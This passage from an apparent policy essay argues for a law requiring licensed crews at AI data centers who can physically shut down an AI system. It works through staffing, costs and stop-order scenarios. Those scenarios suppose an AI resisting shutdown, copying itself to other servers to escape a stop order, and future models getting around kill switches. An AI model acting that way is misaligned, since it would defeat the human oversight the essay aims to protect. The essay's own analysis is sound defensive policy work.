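The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose flights with two pilots have one fatal accident per five million flights. Showing with 95% confidence that a new kind of crew was at least as safe would take about 15 million flights without a fatal accident, by the same arithmetic as for the drills. At 1,000 flights a day, that would take 41 years. The 1981 task force could use a real record because two-pilot jets were already flying. Supporters of a lone pilot during cruise can't collect such a record until a regulator allows the flights.

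In the regulation of American railroads, the decision on crew size has depended partly on who had the burden of proof. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring two people on most trains, while admitting that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, partly for lack of such evidence. In 2024, under a different administration, it adopted a two-person rule and required many railroads that wanted smaller crews to assess the risk first. This shifted the burden of proof to the railroads, though trains had changed little since 2019.

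"Equal safety" also depends on which crew is used for comparison. Suppose a regulator approves five crew reductions in a row, each of which raises the chance of missing a stop order by 10%. No single reduction looks serious, but after the fifth, the chance is 61% higher than with the original crew. Regulators should therefore compare every request with the original crew rather than the most recent one.

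A staffing target can shrink without anyone proving that the change is safe. In 2026, the FAA cut its target for controllers, mostly by changing its assumption about how often they are available. Its AI system for managing airspace, also a 2026 project, could eventually lower the target too. If the software spread flights out more evenly, the FAA would need fewer working positions at the busiest times under its staffing model. That might be safe, but no rule would require the FAA to show it. The AI system would not by itself change the number of certified controllers a tower needs to keep two jobs separate.

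People whose jobs depend on a staffing rule are usually its most determined defenders. They know the work, attend the hearings and can threaten to strike. They may defend a rule even after the reason for it has gone. Railroad firemen once shoveled coal into steam engines, and their unions kept many of them on diesel locomotives, which burned no coal. Congress sent the dispute over these jobs to arbitration in 1963, and the arbitrators let railroads eliminate most of them.

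Manufacturers and operators have the opposite interest, and governments sometimes share it. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the September proposal is part of the NRC's response to an executive order to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

AI data centers have no established profession of licensed shutdown operators to defend a staffing rule. A new law would create that profession, but its members might take years to organize, while the companies already have lawyers and lobbyists. The people the rule protects live all over the world and would probably never hear about a request to cut a night crew from six to four. The regulator should have to publish each request and hear from the staff and independent experts before deciding.

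### When fewer people are safer

The case for smaller crews rests on safety as well as profit. Some of the worst accidents happened because people interfered with equipment that was working, as the operators did at Three Mile Island. A reactor that cools itself whatever its operators do would have avoided that mistake, and would also protect the public if the operators were asleep, sick or taking bribes.

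Extra people can also make one another less effective. Each may assume that someone else is watching, as the experiments on monitoring suggested, and each has to spend time talking to the others. Giving more people access increases the number who could commit sabotage or make a mistake, such as unplugging the wrong cable in a data hall. In some areas of a nuclear plant, each additional worker also receives a radiation dose.

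Old staffing rules may also be based on outdated designs. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* compares the older nuclear rules to a law written as if every vehicle had four wheels. A company with a different design must then spend time and money explaining why it should be exempt. If that delays safer reactors, an unnecessary staffing requirement could make the public less safe overall.

In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen inside the container and the absence of people to bump into the equipment had helped. This was a single experiment, but it makes it quite believable that an unstaffed data center could be more reliable than a staffed one.

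### Why equal safety is the wrong test for AI

A reactor's operators are there to keep it from harming people. If a design protects people equally well without them, the reason for requiring them is mostly gone, and the NRC can sensibly approve a smaller crew.

A staffing rule for AI would be meant to keep people able to stop the system. Suppose a company builds a data center in which robots replace broken parts and software runs the power and cooling. It applies to remove its crew and shows that the site has fewer fires, leaks and outages than a staffed one. It would have a good case under an ordinary equal-safety test. But people could no longer stop the site by refusing to work there, and there might be nobody near the breakers at night. Better automation would strengthen the company's application while leaving people with less control.

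This could happen at a particularly bad time, because a company could show that it no longer needed people at about the point Cotra calls adequacy, just as workers lost the ability to halt the site by leaving. Under an equal-safety test, the loss of that leverage would count as a reason to remove the remaining staff.

Including a hostile AI system among the hazards would improve the regulator's test, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such a system would resist a shutdown. A company could estimate once in a million years and a critic once in ten, and no record of past accidents could show which was right. A regulator that needed a number would be tempted to use the one that fit the evidence so far, which includes almost no cases of the event the rule exists to prevent.

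A better test would check directly whether people could still stop the system. A company that wanted a smaller crew would have to show that the remaining people could carry out every kind of stop within the time limit, with the remote controls unavailable and the AI system assumed to be working against them. This test would allow some reductions. For example, a simple mechanical switch outside the building might let two people do a job that previously took four. A sealed hall full of nitrogen could also pass if people could cut its power safely from outside.

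The law would need to state plainly that staff are required so that people remain able to stop the system. If it said only that staff were there for "safe operation", a company could argue, as under the NRC's exemption rule, that they were no longer needed for that purpose. With the more specific wording, that argument would fail unless the company had preserved that ability. Legislators should also set a minimum crew that the regulator could not waive, because a regulator under pressure to encourage AI might accept weak evidence that people could still stop the system.

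Cost would be a poor reason to waive that minimum at the largest sites. The 31 employees in the earlier six-post example would cost about $4.7 million a year, assuming $150,000 each. By the earlier estimate, the Wisconsin site would lose that much in just over five hours of downtime. The minimum would be a greater burden on a small site, which is a reason to limit the law to large ones.

Even this test would preserve only the switch, not people's ability to stop the site by walking out. The regulator could at least track the loss of that ability by requiring each company to report how long its site could run with nobody there. If that time rose from three weeks to three years, the regulator should treat the increase as a warning, even if the company presented it as an improvement in reliability.

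## A worked rule for an AI data center

A legislature could write the rule below for an AI campus with ten equal data halls spread over about a mile and computing equipment that draws one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). The campus and the requirements are invented for illustration.

| Part of the rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Posts | Eight at all hours: a duty officer, a network technician, five electrical operators and a spare |
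| Employer | The regulator for the duty officers, the company that runs the buildings for everyone else |
| License | A personal license, with an endorsement for this campus |
| Stops | Cut all outside network links within 5 minutes, power down every hall within 15, and cut site power within 60 |
| Triggers | A signed stop order, a missing permission signal, or physical signs of tampering |
| Drills | Random calls every night, a practice order every month, a one-hour stop of one hall every quarter, and each year a one-hour stop of the whole site and a day-long stop of one hall |
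| Missing staff | Two hours to find a replacement, then two halls go dark for each missing person |
| Penalty | Twice the market value of the computing for every hour past a deadline |

Each electrical operator covers two halls and needs six minutes per hall. Filling eight posts around the clock takes 44 employees, allowing for leave, training and half-hour handovers. The AI developer would still decide whether to end a computing job through software.

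The regulator employs the duty officers because the company might order its own staff to keep the servers running. Similarly, American slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for commercial sale unless a government inspector is present. A levy on the company could pay the officers' wages.

### What is cheap and what is expensive

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that a gigawatt of AI data center costs about $50 billion to $60 billion. With as much computing per megawatt as Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the campus would have the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, an hour of lost computing would cost about $2.4 million. As a rough check, spreading $55 billion over five years gives about $1.3 million an hour for the buildings and equipment alone.

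The payroll estimate again assumes $150,000 per employee. The median American electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the assumption leaves room for benefits, night-shift pay and a premium for the license.

| Item | Cost per year | Equivalent in lost computing for the whole campus |
|---|---|---|
| 44 employees | $6.6 million | 2.7 hours |
| Vetting and testing them, at $10,000 each | $0.4 million | 11 minutes |
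| Four one-hour stops of one hall | $1.0 million | 24 minutes |
| One one-hour stop of the whole site | $2.4 million | 1 hour |
| One day-long stop of one hall | $5.8 million | 2.4 hours |
| Total | $16.2 million | 6.7 hours |

The annual payroll for these staff is about 0.01% of what the campus cost to build, and the whole rule costs about 0.03%. Lockable breakers, separate meters and a device for checking orders would add a one-time cost, but even $50 million would be about 0.1% of the construction cost.

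Downtime is the expensive part of the rule. Taking six hours to return to full capacity after the annual site-wide stop would add $14.5 million and nearly double the yearly total. A mistaken order that shut the campus for a day would cost $58 million, or almost nine years of payroll. A company opposing the rule would therefore have more reason to contest who may order a stop, and on what evidence, than the size of the crew.

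### A stop order at 3 a.m.

At 3:00 a siren sounds in the control room. The duty officer checks the order's signature, warns the grid operator, and has sent everyone out by 3:02. The network technician disconnects the outside links by 3:05. Each electrical operator opens and padlocks both power feeds to one hall by 3:08 and to a second by 3:14. The grid operator needs the warning because about 500 megawatts of demand disappears at 3:08 and another 500 at 3:14.

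Suppose one operator is asleep. If the spare sets out at 3:03, the last hall is shut down at 3:15, exactly at the deadline. If nobody notices until 3:05, the campus misses the deadline by two minutes. Everyone should therefore have to acknowledge the order by radio within a minute. If two operators are missing, colleagues who have finished their own halls can shut down the remaining ones by about 3:20.

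The rule works well here because the crew knows what to do and nobody is resisting. But it would be too slow to stop a model that began copying itself out at 3:00 over a fast, uncapped connection.

### A copy at another site

Suppose the same order arrives, but the model had copied itself to another company's servers the previous afternoon. The crew shuts down the campus on time, but the copy keeps running. A two-terabyte model would fit on one or two of the newest eight-processor servers, and no sensible staffing law would require a crew for so few machines.

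Stopping the campus would still deprive the model of a lot of computing power, and the campus's network records might show where the copy went. The bill in the U.S. Congress would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and activity records. The crew should therefore keep the machines that store those records on a separate power supply and disconnected from the network.

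An order in June 2026 shows how a government can reach the copies of a model that a company knows about. The U.S. Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic disabled the models for every customer late on Friday, June 12. The company also had to ask Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later.

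Nobody had to open a breaker, because both companies cooperated and the order concerned access to the models, not the servers. Anthropic also knew which cloud company to call. A regulator could make such orders more reliable if it required every developer to keep a current list of the sites where each model runs. But neither the list nor the crews would help with a copy running on a stolen account or in a country that ignored the order. The staffing rule fails in this scenario unless someone acts before the copying starts.

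### An employer that tells staff to ignore the order

In the third scenario, the order is genuine, but a vice president phones the control room to say that the company's lawyers are challenging it and that nobody may touch a breaker.

The law can settle the legal question in advance. Under the American bill, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. If the government didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The clause tabled in the UK Parliament would let the High Court cancel certain enforcement measures and award compensation. With rules like these, an operator could tell the vice president that the order must be followed tonight even if the company appeals.

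Some of the crew might still obey the vice president. If all seven company employees did, the duty officer could cut the network links alone in a few minutes and then shut down the ten halls in an hour. The campus would be off shortly after 4:00, about 50 minutes late. If one operator helped, the halls would take half an hour.

The company could also lock the officer out of the switchgear rooms. If the utility then disconnected the campus, the campus could run on its generators, perhaps for days, unless the police forced their way in. The British clause provides for something like this by allowing ministers to take powers to close premises and turn off systems.

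Fines have to be large to change the company's decision. The American bill's maximum fine is $20 million a day, and this campus would produce that much worth of computing in a little over eight hours. A company that defied the order for a day could pay the fine and still have about $38 million left, before running costs. The illustrative rule would fine it twice the value of the computing, or $116 million for that day.

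The rule would probably restrain a single reckless company. It would fail if the government also wanted to keep the model running, for instance because the military depended on it. The regulator might then never send the order, or might soon follow it with a signed release.

### Chip factories and power plants

A 15-minute deadline would make little sense at a chip factory, since stopping the factory doesn't affect AI systems that are already running. An order could instead require the factory to start no new wafers and hold finished chips in its warehouse. This would avoid spoiling the three months of work already on the production line. A leading factory also has thousands of employees, so a law wouldn't need to create a night crew. The law would need to require licensed people who could confirm that the factory had stopped shipping, though an inspector could check much of this from delivery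 records.

At a power plant on a shared grid, a stop order could hurt other customers more than the data center, which would switch to its generators if the grid failed. The rule should therefore cover only plants that feed an AI campus directly. Staffing two posts at such a plant would take 11 more employees and cost about $1.7 million a year.

Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that people in Texas call the grid operator's emergency power to disconnect large electricity users a "kill switch". The name is exaggerated, because one provision of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* lets the customer either run its backup generators or cut its use. The law counts generators as backup if they can supply at least half of the site's demand (COMPASS, 2025). A site with enough generators could therefore obey the order without turning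 off any servers.

### What the law already requires

No American or British law in force appears to require a data center to keep people on site who can shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the American bill with a Republican colleague on July 23, 2026. A supporter quoted by his office said that no law even guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that included a shutdown requirement. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI instead requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

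Some laws come close. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to give human overseers a stop button or something similar, but that duty covers the product's design, not a building. In Québec, the public utility can make cryptocurrency miners cut their power use to 5% of a recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. That rule protects the grid, but it shows that large computing sites can accept interruption as a condition of getting power.

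The American bill would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a model that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, suspend users and shut the model down. The government could order a shutdown if, for example, unintended behavior killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage. The government would then have to verify compliance, possibly through an on-site inspection.

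Both proposals have gaps that would matter at the imagined campus. The American bill covers companies that offer a model to outsiders, and the British clause covers emergencies caused by AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services. An unreleased model could fall outside both. The American list of incidents also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The attacks on real organizations in 2026 began in safety tests, so a company might argue that the government had no power to intervene. That argument would be weak once the agents had left the controlled environment, but the attack could be over before anyone settled the dispute.

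The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Alex Sobel's clause would supply one of these powers, but it does not appear among the Commons votes listed in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers as a "vital safety net", according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

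After rejecting the idea, the government moved toward investigating AI security incidents. An amendment of October 19 is meant to help it learn how they happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new government clause would also give it wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The bill was due for a major vote on November 24, according to Martin's *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026).

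Voluntary promises don't fill the gap. In Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves, but they didn't promise to station anyone near the breakers. TechTarget advises businesses to consider shutdown capabilities in their contracts with AI vendors before any law requires them. That might help a customer stop using a model, but not shut the model down for everyone.

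### Objections

Companies might build their next campus abroad, but the direct cost of the rule is a poor reason to do so. A gigawatt campus uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour changes its annual electricity bill by $88 million, more than five times the cost of the rule. Tsveklova and Jamison (2025), two lawyers at Weil, judged in *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers* that Texas remained attractive to large electricity users despite its new law. They wrote within weeks of the law taking effect, so their judgment was more a forecast than evidence.

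Fear of a politically motivated shutdown could drive companies away more than wages would. Appeals and compensation for wrongful orders would help. Moving the servers might not remove the risk, since the June order led Anthropic to disable its models worldwide. The United States can risk driving companies away more easily than a small country with two or three large sites can.

Eight people might also be unable to stop an AI system much more capable than they are, and they probably couldn't stop one that had already spread. But they might help while dangerous systems still need large sites, because even a very intelligent system can't close a padlocked breaker unless a person or machine is there to do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the crew had a 10% chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster. The rule would pay for itself if such a disaster would otherwise start at this campus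 at least once in about 6,200 years. If the crew sometimes stopped the system by mistake, the disaster would have to be more likely than that to justify the rule, and nobody knows the true probability.

Legislators who copy the rule worry too little about false assurance, because a crew is easy to photograph and its limits are hard to explain. If the rule prevented 10% of disasters but led officials to accept 20% more risk, disasters would become 8% more common. The June order could encourage this mistake, since it worked quickly with a willing company and models that put up no reported resistance. DW notes that even the American bill would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, and that future models might get around a kill switch. The regulator should publish failed drills and a plain list of what the crew can't stop, starting with copies of the model running elsewhere. Officials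 should not be allowed to cite the crew as a reason to approve a more dangerous model.

The objection about money is harder to answer. The $16.2 million a year would pay for about 32 AI safety researchers at $500,000 each. Better monitoring also protects every site where a model runs, rather than the single site a crew protects, and it would have been far more useful in the incidents of 2026. If a company had to choose, it should improve its monitoring first.

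A law doesn't have to make that choice, because a company that can spend $55 billion on a campus can pay for both. A legislature that wanted to save money could accept a slower shutdown. Staffing three posts would take 17 employees and cost about $2.6 million a year. The staff on duty could still cut the network links in five minutes, but they would need about half an hour to power down all ten halls. The other five posts would cost about $4 million a year and save roughly 15 minutes, so they are worth paying for only if the regulator expects dangers for which 15 minutes would matter.
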